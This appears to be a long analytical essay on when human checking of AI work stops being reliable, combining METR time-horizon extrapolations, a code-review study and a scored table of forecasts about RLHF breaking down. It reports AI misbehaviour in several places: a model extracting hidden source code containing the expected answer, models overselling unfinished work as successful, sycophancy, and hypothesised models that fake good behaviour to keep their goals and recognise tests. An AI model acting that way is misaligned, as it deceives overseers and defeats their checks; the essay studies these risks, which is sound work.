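Much of this dispute comes from the two meanings of "when", a capability level and a date. Verifiable rewards needn't change the capability level at which a tenancy lawyer with an hour to spare starts to misjudge a model's letters. But they make models reach that level sooner, and they reduce the share of training that depends on the lawyer. So the first reading is right about how much of AI training a breakdown would affect, and the second is probably right about the date for tasks that still rely on human evaluation.

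Training on verifiable rewards might also lower the capability level at which human evaluation becomes unreliable. A model that has learned to pass tests by any available means could bring that habit to work that people judge, making it more misleading than that of an equally capable model trained differently. Greenblatt's experience and the rise in OLMo 3's sycophancy during training on verifiable rewards both suggest this, but neither shows how large the effect is.

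The set of hard-to-check tasks isn't fixed, though. Some researchers argued in 2026 that a task can look unverifiable because current models do it so badly. If every attempt is hopeless, even an excellent check can't distinguish better attempts from worse ones, much as a group of eight wrong answers gives the policy no training signal. Once some attempts are partly right, a checklist can identify the better ones, and training can begin.

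In a small test, twelve OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, each made three attempts to reproduce a published experiment in which two programs compete to convince a judge which digit a picture shows. Graded pass or fail, nearly every attempt failed until GPT-5, so the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Graded against a list of 14 requirements, the models had been improving since GPT-3.5. In 2023, the task would have looked poorly suited to verifiable rewards, even though the same 14 requirements would have applied.

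This is a good reason not to treat today's boundary as permanent, but it covers only one of the reasons a task may be hard to check. The experiment had already been published, so someone could list what a correct version must contain. No such list exists for a new research idea or for the choice of when to mention the photographs.

As the models improved, their errors in the test also became harder to see. GPT-3's code was obviously useless. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote programs that looked mostly correct, but some contained mistakes such as a missing minus sign, which made the two competing programs cooperate.

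## How fast AI tasks are outgrowing human checking

An evaluator can find a missing minus sign in a one-page program within minutes, but finding one in a program that would have taken a person two weeks to write could take days. If checking time grows with task length, even an expert with a fixed number of hours will eventually have too little time to check the work. Lack of time is only one reason evaluators miss errors, but it is the easiest to forecast because METR has measured how quickly the tasks AI can complete are getting longer.

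### A crossing date

Let $H$ be the time horizon now, meaning the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the best models complete half the time. Suppose it doubles every $D$ months. Let $c$ be the time needed to check a piece of work, as a fraction of the time a person would need to do it, and let $B$ be the hours a developer can afford per judgement. After $t$ months, checking a task at the horizon takes $cH \cdot 2^{t/D}$ hours. That reaches the budget when

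$$t = D \log_2\!\left(\frac{B}{cH}\right).$$

It makes sense to examine tasks near the 50% horizon, because training is most effective on tasks where some attempts succeed and others fail.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a brief news summary. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing, a 12-hour task needs 1.2 hours of checking. Checking time would then reach an eight-hour budget after 2.7 doublings, or 11 months at four months per doubling. The table gives the month when checking time reaches the same eight-hour budget for other values.

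| Checking time as a share of doing time | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.5 | March 2026 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
| c = 0.1 | October 2026 | January 2027 | September 2027 |
| c = 0.02 | April 2027 | October 2027 | January 2029 |

This illustrates how sensitive the date is to its inputs and isn't a forecast. The earliest and latest dates are nearly three years apart, and all the values are defensible. Halving $c$ or doubling $B$ delays the date by exactly one doubling time.

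Some of these dates, such as March 2026, have already passed, and RLHF did not stop. The formula estimates when a full check of the longest feasible tasks will cost more than the budget. A developer who reaches that point can raise the budget, train on shorter tasks, or let evaluators skim. Skimming is the cheapest option, but it is the one that damages the training signal.

Human checking could still be possible after it exceeds a budget of eight hours per judgement. Gao and colleagues' reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and 2,000 judgements at eight hours each would occupy eight people for a year. Raising the budget to 80 hours per judgement would occupy 80 people for a year. If horizons double every four months, it would delay the point at which checking exceeds the budget by 13 months. A large AI company could pay 80 people, but in some subjects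 it might not find that many who are good enough.

### What METR has measured

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a person needs. The model's 50% horizon is the human completion time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

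In its *Time Horizon 1.1* update, METR (2026) estimated time horizons of 3.5 minutes for an early GPT-4, one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3.6 hours for GPT-5 and 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The estimated doubling time is shorter when the trend starts later, falling from 196 days for models since 2019 to 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. It also depends on the tasks used. For models since 2023, it was 165 days instead of 131 on METR's previous task set, which shares many tasks with the new one.

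The individual values are uncertain too. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 2.8 to 12.2 hours, a span of two doublings, or about eight months in the crossing date. (METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so its current values differ somewhat from these.)

The measurements are least reliable for the longest tasks, which matter most here. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model often fails, and the latest models fail few of the tasks in the set. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. In May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Above that length, the result depends mostly on the shape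 of the fitted curve and on a handful of tasks.

Cheating adds a further difficulty. METR (2026) reported detecting more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. With a four-month doubling time and $c = 0.1$, the lower of the model's two horizons given above, 11 hours, puts the crossing in June 2027. The higher one, 270 hours, puts it in November 2025, seven months before METR published the evaluation.

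Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's most recent measurements in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

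Growth might also be speeding up. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, based on the company's own index of benchmark scores, according to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If time horizon growth had sped up by the same factor, a doubling time of seven months would have fallen to 3.7 months. But the index doesn't measure time horizons, and the recent horizon trend may already include the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, however, argues that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing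 budgets.

### Long tasks that need no human judge

A bigger problem for the extrapolation is that METR scores its tasks automatically, so the formula applies growth measured on work that needs no human evaluator to work that does. METR acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work and that models do substantially worse when people score their output as a whole.

OpenAI's internal figures suggest a lower starting point for messier work. Its November 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, estimated how often the company's agents completed real research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing code for systems that run finished models.

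These figures imply a 50% horizon of at most perhaps three hours in October 2026. With a four-month doubling time and $c = 0.1$, the crossing then falls in May 2028, 16 months later than METR's series suggests.

It is less clear that growth on real work is slower. In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the task length they could handle at that modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that at a stricter standard of 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's chart would predict. Both could be true if agents are learning to finish long tasks sometimes but not reliably, although METR's own 50% and 80% trends have been very similar.

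The choice between the 50% and 80% horizons affects the estimated crossing date even if both grow at the same rate. If the 80% horizon were a fifth of the 50% horizon, using it would put the crossing about nine months later.

Human evaluators may have less time than the lower horizons imply, because they have to check failures as well as successes. A model that can't do a 40-hour task may still produce something that looks like 40 hours of work, and an evaluator needs time to discover that it isn't. The task length that matters for evaluation may therefore be the longest at which a model's output looks plausible, which can be well beyond any horizon METR measures.

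Automatic scoring doesn't end human checking either. METR searches its runs for signs of cheating, and then several people review the suspicious ones, which helps explain why an evaluation takes at least a week or two. Someone must also check that the answer key is right. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, says this becomes the bottleneck past a certain difficulty. His example is a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions. It asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth as a share of terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, even though chemists expect it to be a solid and fairly reactive, and the few atoms ever made came from a laboratory.

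### How long checking takes

The crossing date depends more on $c$ than on anything else in the formula, but there is little evidence about the value of $c$. Three comparisons already mentioned give a rough range.

- NeurIPS reviewers spend about 12 hours on a paper that took about 1,000 hours to write, so $c$ is about 0.012.
- GDPval's graders needed over an hour to compare two pieces of work of a kind that takes a professional about seven hours. That puts $c$ at 0.14 or more per comparison.
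- Hard2Verify's annotators spent 153 minutes grading and reviewing an average proof. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad have 90 minutes per problem, so if the problems were of that kind, $c$ would be about 1.7.

The last figure contradicts the usual assumption that checking is quicker than doing. The comparison is uneven, though, because the annotators had to judge every step and a contestant may not solve the problem.

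These are the hours people spent, which may be fewer than they needed. Agreement was modest at both NeurIPS and GDPval, and reviewers can work quickly if that level of agreement is good enough. Estimating $c$ properly would require planting mistakes in work of different lengths and measuring how long evaluators take to reach a fixed error rate.

The formula also assumes that $c$ stays the same as tasks grow. It may fall, since in the first two figures a task about 140 times as long took only about 12 times as long to check, roughly as it would if checking time grew with the square root of task length. If that pattern held, with $c = 0.1$ at 12 hours and task length doubling every four months, the crossing would come after 22 months instead of 11, in December 2027. But two data points from unrelated kinds of work can't establish this relationship, and reviewers of long papers may check less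 of them.

### When code outran its reviewers

AI-written work has grown fastest relative to the number of people who check it in software, where companies keep records of both. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before it is merged into the code. The company reached the goal in the tenth month. By then, its own labels attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

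The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. He and colleagues report what happened to review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

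Because the total number of changes had tripled, people still reviewed more of them than before. The number that received a written human comment rose by roughly two thirds, about as much as the number of reviewers. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Each reviewer therefore commented on about as many changes as before, and most of the extra changes were ones that a person approved without comment or that only AI reviewed. The typical change had also grown, from 35 lines to 61.

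The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and fixes didn't become more common after AI-written changes. Much of the old review may have been unnecessary, but He and colleagues are cautious about concluding this because these measures miss security incidents, code that is hard to maintain, and undiscovered defects. The company was also unusually keen on AI and set no limit on spending, so the effects may be smaller at other companies.

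The study doesn't provide a value for $c$. It found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer from first human review to merging, but this is calendar time, which includes time spent waiting for someone to look at the change. The study does suggest that volume matters, which the formula leaves out. The company ran short of reviewers because there were more changes, and even the larger ones were only a few dozen lines long. A developer running RLHF has more control over volume, since it decides how many judgements to buy.

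If a developer had used reviews like this company's as training labels, much as the Qwen team used engineers' replies, approvals without comment would have risen from 56% to about 70% of human verdicts. The labels would not show which reviewers had read the code.

Studies of public code provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people made with AI help received no review or comment from anyone else. Some of this may have little to do with AI, since many small projects have never had much review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter and found that reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for both AI-written and other code. People reviewed AI-written changes less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared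 after weighting by contributor. The gap therefore seems to come more from who uses AI and how closely others read their work than from reviewers treating AI-written code differently.

AI reviewers haven't clearly solved the problem of volume. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people, 82% of whom had used AI to review code. The researchers looked for a link between using AI for review and having less difficulty with the number of reviews, but their results did not support the idea that AI removes this difficulty. Interviews suggested that people turn to AI review because they are already overloaded, which could hide a real benefit.

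### What a formal proof settles

Mathematics can avoid this problem in a way that most software can't, because Lean checks the proof itself and a person only has to read the statement and its definitions. That may take an hour whether the proof is ten pages long or ten thousand, so $c$ falls towards zero as proofs get longer, and there is no crossing date.

An extreme case, if it holds up, is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved it, and that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 24 working years to read the long version and about five weeks to read the short one. The claim is secondhand and, given the importance of the problem, needs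 better confirmation than a newsletter.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. OpenAI said the results without a formal proof could contain errors. At Hard2Verify's rate of about two and a half hours per proof, one person could grade 722 proofs in a working year. If each took 12 hours, as a NeurIPS review does, the job would take more than four working years, and careful refereeing of a research proof may well take longer. The total number of hours is manageable, but few people know any one area of mathematics well enough to do the work.

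Counting the formal proofs that Lean accepts is much easier than counting the other manuscripts that independent mathematicians have confirmed since October. Without the second count, readers can tell from the release how quickly a model can produce mathematics, but not how much of it is correct.

After Lean accepts a proof, people still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. A careless formal version of Goldbach's conjecture might state that every even number that is the sum of two primes is the sum of two primes, and Lean would immediately accept a proof of that. Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is new or valuable. Ding and colleagues' survey of AI research systems found that only 38% of the 24 working systems reported any method of checking novelty.

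Outside mathematics, such checks are rare. Nine of the systems that Ding and colleagues examined ran the whole research cycle without a person, but in seven of them the cycle amounted to mechanical re-runs. Only one had an external check on its results inside the cycle, and that system predates large language models.

### Where unaided checking stands

In late 2026, how well people can check AI output depends heavily on the kind of work. In the table, "adequate" means suitable evaluators with an ordinary budget can still tell better work from worse. "Strained" means they often miss errors or need more time than developers usually pay for. "Replaced" means something other than an unaided person now does most of the checking. The boundaries are rough, and several rows could change category with a different evaluator.

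In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The staff's opinion was the only measure, so the test can't show whether they overlooked a good idea. It therefore doesn't establish that people are comfortably ahead of models on research ideas.

| Kind of work | Unaided human checking | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tone and style of chat answers | Adequate | People's preference is most of what quality means here. Lambert notes that developers still rely on human comparisons for what benchmarks can't measure. |
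| Facts in summaries and short answers | Strained, though more time would help | Crowdworkers with about three minutes missed around four in five factual errors. |
| Specialist science questions | Inadequate for outsiders, strained for specialists | On GPQA, skilled outsiders got 34% right with web access, and people trained in the field got 65%. |
| Everyday software | Partly replaced by tests and AI review | At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI reviewed 84% of changes and people reviewed 68%. |
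| Mathematics with a formal proof | Replaced, except for the statement and its importance | Lean checks every step, whatever the length. |
| Mathematics without a formal proof | Strained | Grading and reviewing one proof took over two and a half hours, and two specialists at first found false proofs convincing. |
| Professional documents and business decisions | Strained | An hour per comparison produced about 71% agreement, but specialists still ranked the best human answers above every model's 74% of the time. |
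| Research ideas and the design of evaluations | Apparently adequate, but hardly tested | METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful, according to Newsroom America. |
| Long-term strategy and advice | Unknown | Results arrive late, and there are few comparable cases to learn from. |

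## What forecasters have predicted, and how the predictions have fared

Researchers who predict that RLHF will fail rarely give a date, although a formula for how long checking takes can produce one once someone fills in the numbers. Most name a capability level, usually a vague one, and some describe only the kind of failure they expect. Many of these predictions are therefore hard to score, though a few have already proved right or wrong.

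### Early warnings

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, was among the first to warn about its limits. In a 2017 post, which he republished in 2018 and 2019, he discussed alignment methods that work on current systems but will stop working as AI improves. He wrote that people easily become too optimistic about when such a method will break down, and that insisting on methods that will keep working would make it easier to stay honest.

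According to this forecast, other people's forecasts will place the breakdown later than it happens. It includes no level or date, and nobody can score it until RLHF has broken down on some important kind of work.

Christiano was too optimistic about how soon better methods would arrive. He had hoped to apply RLHF to language models by mid-2018 and to have a prototype of amplification, in which people use AI systems to solve parts of a task, by the end of that year. He later said both schedules were about 2.5 times too short. He also expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and was off by about two orders of magnitude. If a developer plans to switch methods just before RLHF fails, either kind of error could mean that the replacement isn't ready in time.

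In March 2022 Leike began a series of essays about extending RLHF to tasks that people find hard to evaluate. He argued that plain RLHF would not scale to these tasks and that evaluators would need help from AI. He gave no date, but his prediction is easier to test than most because it is about tasks.

In an early 2023 essay defending his work on RLHF, Christiano expected two difficulties: the consequences of an AI system's actions are hard to evaluate, and a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to correct it. He thought it very unclear whether these problems would become fatal before or after AI had completely transformed society. In his view, almost all the arguments for them apply only above human level, and nobody knows how far above. He thought the existing arguments made deception plausible but could not justify giving it a probability of 90% rather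 than 50%.

A fatal failure of RLHF well below human level would count against this view. Above human level, Christiano's range is so wide that almost any outcome would fit it.

### OpenAI's four-year goal

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, to work out how to align superintelligence. According to the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), people "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us", so RLHF and other current techniques won't scale to superintelligence. OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade.

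It is hard to imagine evidence against this prediction, because few would call a system much smarter than people if people could reliably supervise everything it did. The prediction also doesn't cover systems that are only slightly smarter than people, or much smarter at only one kind of work.

The announcement is better known for OpenAI's goal of solving the core technical problems within four years. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, speaking to Filan, took this to mean by mid-2027. The deadline was a target for finding a remedy and did not imply that RLHF would fail in 2027. When an 80,000 Hours listener asked whether he expected human-level AI in four years, Leike said nobody knew how much time there was. The team had picked an ambitious deadline it thought it could meet, and hoped to finish well before anyone needed the solution. He thought the approach was "pretty likely"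 to work.

Leike made more testable claims in the two interviews. He told Filan that if AI systems were doing the work of millions of alignment researchers, nobody could look at all of it, and reviewers would miss important bugs. He told 80,000 Hours that GPT-4 didn't write whole complicated codebases and wasn't smart enough to hide malicious code from people, but that future models might do both.

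The volume part of Leike's prediction has begun to come true in software, though on a much smaller scale. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of proposed code changes grew faster than the number of reviewers, and more of them went unreviewed. It is unclear whether more bugs got through.

OpenAI also said that, to meet its goal, a solution would have to come with evidence and arguments that convince machine learning and safety researchers. This standard is demanding and fairly easy to check. When the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked Leike how he would know if the effort was failing, Leike named some earlier indicators, including progress on particular research problems and how well the alignment of GPT-5 went. One critic of the plan objected that success with GPT-5 might be no evidence of success with superintelligence.

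OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had left. The company could still meet the goal by other means, but it will probably miss because so little time is left. A miss would mean that the problem was harder than Leike hoped or that OpenAI put too little into it, but it wouldn't be evidence about whether RLHF had broken down.

### A challenge to name the breakdown point

In an online discussion in 2023, an optimist about RLHF challenged its critics to say in advance when it would fail. In 2019, the optimist had thought that a model as capable as GPT-4 might need something like debate to do what people meant rather than what they literally said, avoid harmful side effects, and handle unexpected ethical dilemmas sensibly. In debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. The optimist was surprised that ordinary RLHF with a cautious supervisor turned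 out to be basically enough.

The optimist claimed that it matters enormously how far RLHF gets, even if it doesn't work all the way to superintelligence. Failure below human level would be terrible, but if RLHF failed only somewhere above it, people could first build well-behaved AI systems of roughly human ability, which could then help to align slightly smarter ones. The optimist thought that learning RLHF works for an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, or for one 100 IQ points beyond him, should change a doubter's mind at least somewhat.

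According to the optimist, people who ignore evidence about the breakdown point must either think it doesn't matter or have known exactly where it was all along. The optimist invited anyone in the second group to make a prediction that people could check in two to ten years, and said that "at superintelligence" would be a disappointing answer.

A sceptic took up the challenge. They agreed that the point at which RLHF breaks down matters enormously, and that people would probably be fine if it worked for AIs up to von Neumann's level. But the sceptic was not surprised by GPT-4, and claimed that, if told in 2019 how developers would train it, they would have correctly predicted its behaviour. They called the optimist's two options a false choice and made a two-part prediction.

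The first part was about the kind of system. The sceptic expected, but was not certain, that RLHF would fail in systems that are opaque, highly agentic and highly situationally aware. An agentic system pursues goals over many steps without being told each one, and a situationally aware system understands that it is an AI and can tell when it is being trained or tested. GPT-4 was opaque, but the sceptic considered it not very agentic and thought its situational awareness was probably medium.

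The second part was about what failure would look like. The sceptic did not expect a model to follow its instructions too literally and get a reputation as a bad chatbot, because a capable model has no reason to fail so clumsily. They also suspected that ChatGPT users could already find examples of every failure the optimist thought RLHF had solved, though too few to matter much.

Others in the discussion disagreed about whether RLHF's success was good news. One pointed to Christiano's old warning and suggested that it might be better if RLHF broke down in some obvious way before AI became dangerous, because that would force companies to adopt methods that last. Another welcomed the attention to when RLHF would break down, but thought it very wrong to count its success so far as evidence against the usual worries about misaligned AI.

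The sceptic's prediction is more specific than OpenAI's, but it has no threshold for what counts as "highly agentic". Models in 2026 can work for hours without help and sometimes recognise tests, so they are closer to the sceptic's description than GPT-4 was. Without a threshold, though, the sceptic could reasonably say either that the prediction's conditions have been met or that they haven't.

The second part is even harder to test, because a model that has learned to please its evaluators while pursuing something else would look as good to them as one that RLHF had trained successfully. Leike told 80,000 Hours that a system that truly wants to help and one that only pretends to are indistinguishable while people are watching. An absence of bad behaviour therefore can't refute the sceptic, but other evidence could, such as tests that a model can't recognise as tests or a reliable way to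 read its internal reasoning.

GPT-4o's sycophancy counts against the sceptic in one respect, because it was a failure of RLHF in a model that wasn't especially agentic, and it looked very much like a bad chatbot. But it was mild and OpenAI reversed it within days, so the sceptic could fairly answer that they had a different kind of failure in mind.

The optimist's predictions have also held up only in part. For most ordinary requests, RLHF still does the three things the optimist listed. If the oversold and unfinished work that Greenblatt reported in April 2026 is typical, RLHF is less successful on long and difficult tasks, where models sometimes leave out the hard part and report success instead of doing what the user meant.

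The problem the two of them were debating also differs from the failure of human evaluation. The sceptic's deceptive model could give excellent answers throughout training, and evaluators could judge every one correctly. RLHF would then fail because the model's good behaviour in training didn't carry over to other situations. Better evaluators would delay failures caused by missed errors, but not necessarily this one.

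### "Not yet" in 2024 and 2025

By July 2024 Leike had what he called "some amount of evidence" for his prediction that RLHF will not scale. It came from experiments in which a small model labelled data and a much larger model learned from the labels. The larger model did noticeably better than its small supervisor on a range of ordinary language tasks, but barely better at predicting which responses people prefer, which is what a reward model does. Leike reasoned that once people become the weak supervisors, strong models might end up using only a fraction of their ability.

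This predicts a different failure from the one the sceptic predicts. The model fails to get much better than its evaluators, but it doesn't deceive anyone. Leike called the argument an analogy rather than a proof, because people aren't small language models. A hurried person's mistakes may be very different from a small model's.

Leike said people were "not actually weak supervisors" yet, since anyone hired to look at responses from ChatGPT or Claude could usually tell whether they were good. Even then, this overestimated hurried evaluators. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study had already missed about four in five factual errors, with models weaker than those of mid-2024. Wen and colleagues' evaluators got more than 40% of the reading questions wrong even before the model had any reinforcement learning. Leike's remark was probably right for everyday chat judged by someone with time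 to check.

Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, made a similar judgement in November 2025. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that overseeing a system smarter than you is hard because you have no way to obtain the truth. Developers can find and fix problems when a person can read a record of what a model did and see whether anything is wrong, but a smarter system's actions may be too complex to follow and its problems too subtle to catch.

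Hubinger thought that developers had not reached that stage and that current models were "still safely in the regime" where people could understand what a model was doing by reviewing it directly. Reviewers sometimes needed AI help with long records, but only because there was so much to read.

"Safely" seems too strong for some kinds of work. Feldman and Karbasi, for example, at first found GPT-5's false proofs convincing. But Hubinger was mainly asking whether people can tell that a model has misbehaved, and a model can produce a false proof without misbehaving. RLHF needs evaluators who can also tell whether the work is good. They may lose that ability earlier, because they can often see that a model didn't tamper with the tests even when they can't tell whether its research proposal is sound.

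He also expected misbehaviour to become harder to spot. When models had behaved badly so far, their written reasoning had usually shown why, and developers could bring out the behaviour with invented scenarios. More capable models should be better at hiding it, and there were already signs that models were getting better at recognising tests.

Hubinger gave no date for any of this, but he named a condition that a developer could check: large amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks that require a model to influence the world over a long period, such as running a company. He argues that such tasks reward gathering resources and power, and that a model that develops long-term goals of its own has a reason to fake good behaviour so that training doesn't change those goals. In early 2024 he put the chance of a catastrophic problem from this source at 20–25%. In his view, developers had hardly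 begun such training by late 2025, so the argument was still untested.

In a Redwood Research essay of April 2026, Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that overselling will be much less of a problem within a year. People can score this forecast in April 2027 if they agree on which tasks are comparable to his. But he was predicting how AI models will behave, and developers might fix overselling with AI reviewers or better automatic checks while human evaluation stays as unreliable as before.

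### The record so far

| Prediction | Level or date named | Failure expected | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2017 | None | Methods break down sooner than people expect | Can't be judged before a breakdown |
| The optimist, looking back to 2019 | About GPT-4's level | Plain RLHF might not be enough for acceptable behaviour | Too early |
| Leike, 2022–23 | Tasks people can't evaluate | Evaluators miss important errors | Borne out on some tasks |
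| Christiano, 2023 | Mostly above human level | Missed harms, or sudden bad behaviour | Can't be judged yet |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Systems much smarter than people | People can't supervise reliably | Nearly true by definition |
| OpenAI's goal | Mid-2027 | None (a deadline for a remedy) | Will probably be missed |
| The sceptic, 2023 | Highly agentic, situationally aware systems | Hidden from evaluators | No threshold, and hard to refute |
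| Leike, 2024 | Not yet | Models get little better than their evaluators | "Not yet" was too generous to hurried evaluators |
| Hubinger, 2025 | Systems smarter than people | Problems too subtle to catch | "Not yet" still plausible for misbehaviour |
| Greenblatt, 2026 | April 2027 | Overselling continues (30% chance or less) | Due in April 2027 |

Only one of these predictions placed trouble clearly too early, the one the optimist admitted to having held in 2019. That admission and the sceptic's claim to have expected GPT-4's behaviour all along are both recollections, which are weaker evidence than forecasts written down beforehand.

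The other forecasts have not been proved wrong so far, but this is weak evidence that the forecasters were well calibrated or understand where the limit is. Most of the forecasts gave no date, so they would fit RLHF failing in 2024 or lasting until 2040.

Leike's predictions have fared best, largely because he tied them to tasks. He said which tasks people could still judge and which they soon might not be able to, and researchers have since been able to measure some of them. He also predicted that evaluators would miss errors in work they couldn't evaluate, which is close to a tautology.

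### Does success below human level count?

The sceptic was unimpressed by GPT-4 for a common reason. RLHF works while people can check what a model does, so its success with such models is weak evidence about models that people can't check. The optimist thought that each level of capability passed safely should still count as some evidence.

A made-up example helps separate the two claims. A forecaster divides AI progress into ten steps, five below human level and five above, and thinks RLHF is equally likely to break down at each. If the first five steps pass without a breakdown, the chance that RLHF survives at least two steps above human level doubles, from 30% to 60%. The optimist is therefore right that this is good news, but the chance of a breakdown at the next step also doubles, from 10% to 20%.

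Someone else might have put only 10% on the first five steps together and 90% on the later ones. After the same five steps, each later step's probability rises by only a ninth. They hardly change their mind, though they always thought the breakdown point mattered and never claimed to know exactly where it was. So the sceptic was right that the optimist had offered a false choice.

These predictions are hard to assess because few people recorded their probabilities. In a later discussion, one participant found it odd that RLHF's continued success was changing minds, because they thought it had been obvious three years earlier that RLHF would seem to work for "quite a long time". Another asked how long that was, and whether the first had really seen no chance of failure at current levels. The first said the chance hadn't been zero, but conceded that they had never written down their guesses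 for each level.

A third participant was impressed by how far some models' good behaviour extended beyond the situations they were trained on, and counted this as about one bit of evidence that such methods would hold up. One bit doubles the odds, so someone who had thought this 50% likely would now think it 67% likely.

Behaviour may also change with capability, in which case extrapolating from weaker models would mislead. Hubinger argues that training favours characters that the model can play well. A weak model can try to act as it imagines a superintelligent AI would, but it does this badly, so training discourages the attempt and settles on characters such as the AIs of science fiction, whose villains tend to be obvious. A stronger model could play a superintelligent AI convincingly, and training might then favour that character, including a version that hides bad intentions well. Hubinger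 gives no experiment that shows training switching from one kind of character to the other.

He accepts some evidence from weaker models. He cut his estimate that initial training on text would by itself produce a catastrophically misaligned model from 5–10% to 1–5%, because models had grown a great deal without showing the problem. He gives less weight to the success of human oversight so far, because the condition he worries about, a system too complex for people to check, hasn't occurred yet. His position is consistent, but it means that no amount of success with models people can check would reassure him very much.

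However, models surpass different evaluators at different times, depending on the task. A model is already beyond the evaluator when a non-specialist grades specialist chemistry, or when someone has three minutes to grade an argument about a long story. Researchers can therefore study what RLHF does above the evaluator's level by choosing weaker evaluators and having experts who know the right answers check the results. Leike told Filan that this approach has limits. When his team asked people who couldn't program to find problems in code with AI assistance, the participants didn't know what questions to ask. Even experts disagree about alignment research, which is the work he cares about most.

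The evidence from such tests is mixed. Wen and colleagues' evaluators became worse at spotting wrong answers as training went on, but when Chandna and colleagues repaired the reading task, the model mostly learned to answer correctly. These results suggest that the outcome depends on whether the task is easier for the model to do or to fake, which a forecast based only on a level of intelligence leaves out. Neither result fits the view that RLHF collapses as soon as a model surpasses its evaluators, or the view that its success so far will continue.

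### A forecast that events could settle

A good forecasting question would specify a kind of work, a kind of evaluator and a way to establish the truth. Here is one possibility:

*Before 1 January 2029, will a published study find that further training on specialists' unaided judgements made a leading AI model's professional work worse, although the specialists preferred it?*

It needs some conditions to prevent arguments later:

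- The model is one that its developer offered as its most capable within the 12 months before the experiment.
- Each task would take a professional at least four hours, and training on it uses no automatic check.
- The specialists are qualified in the field, spend at least an hour per comparison and have no AI assistance. Training uses at least 2,000 of their comparisons.
- A separate panel compares work from before and after the training on at least 400 tasks, without knowing which is which. It spends at least five hours per comparison and has any available results or reference solutions.
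- The answer is yes if the specialists prefer the later work and the panel prefers the earlier work, with both results statistically significant at the 95% level.

With 400 comparisons, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so the panel would have to prefer the earlier work at least 55% of the time. Its judgements would take 2,000 hours, about one person's working year, which a large developer could easily afford.

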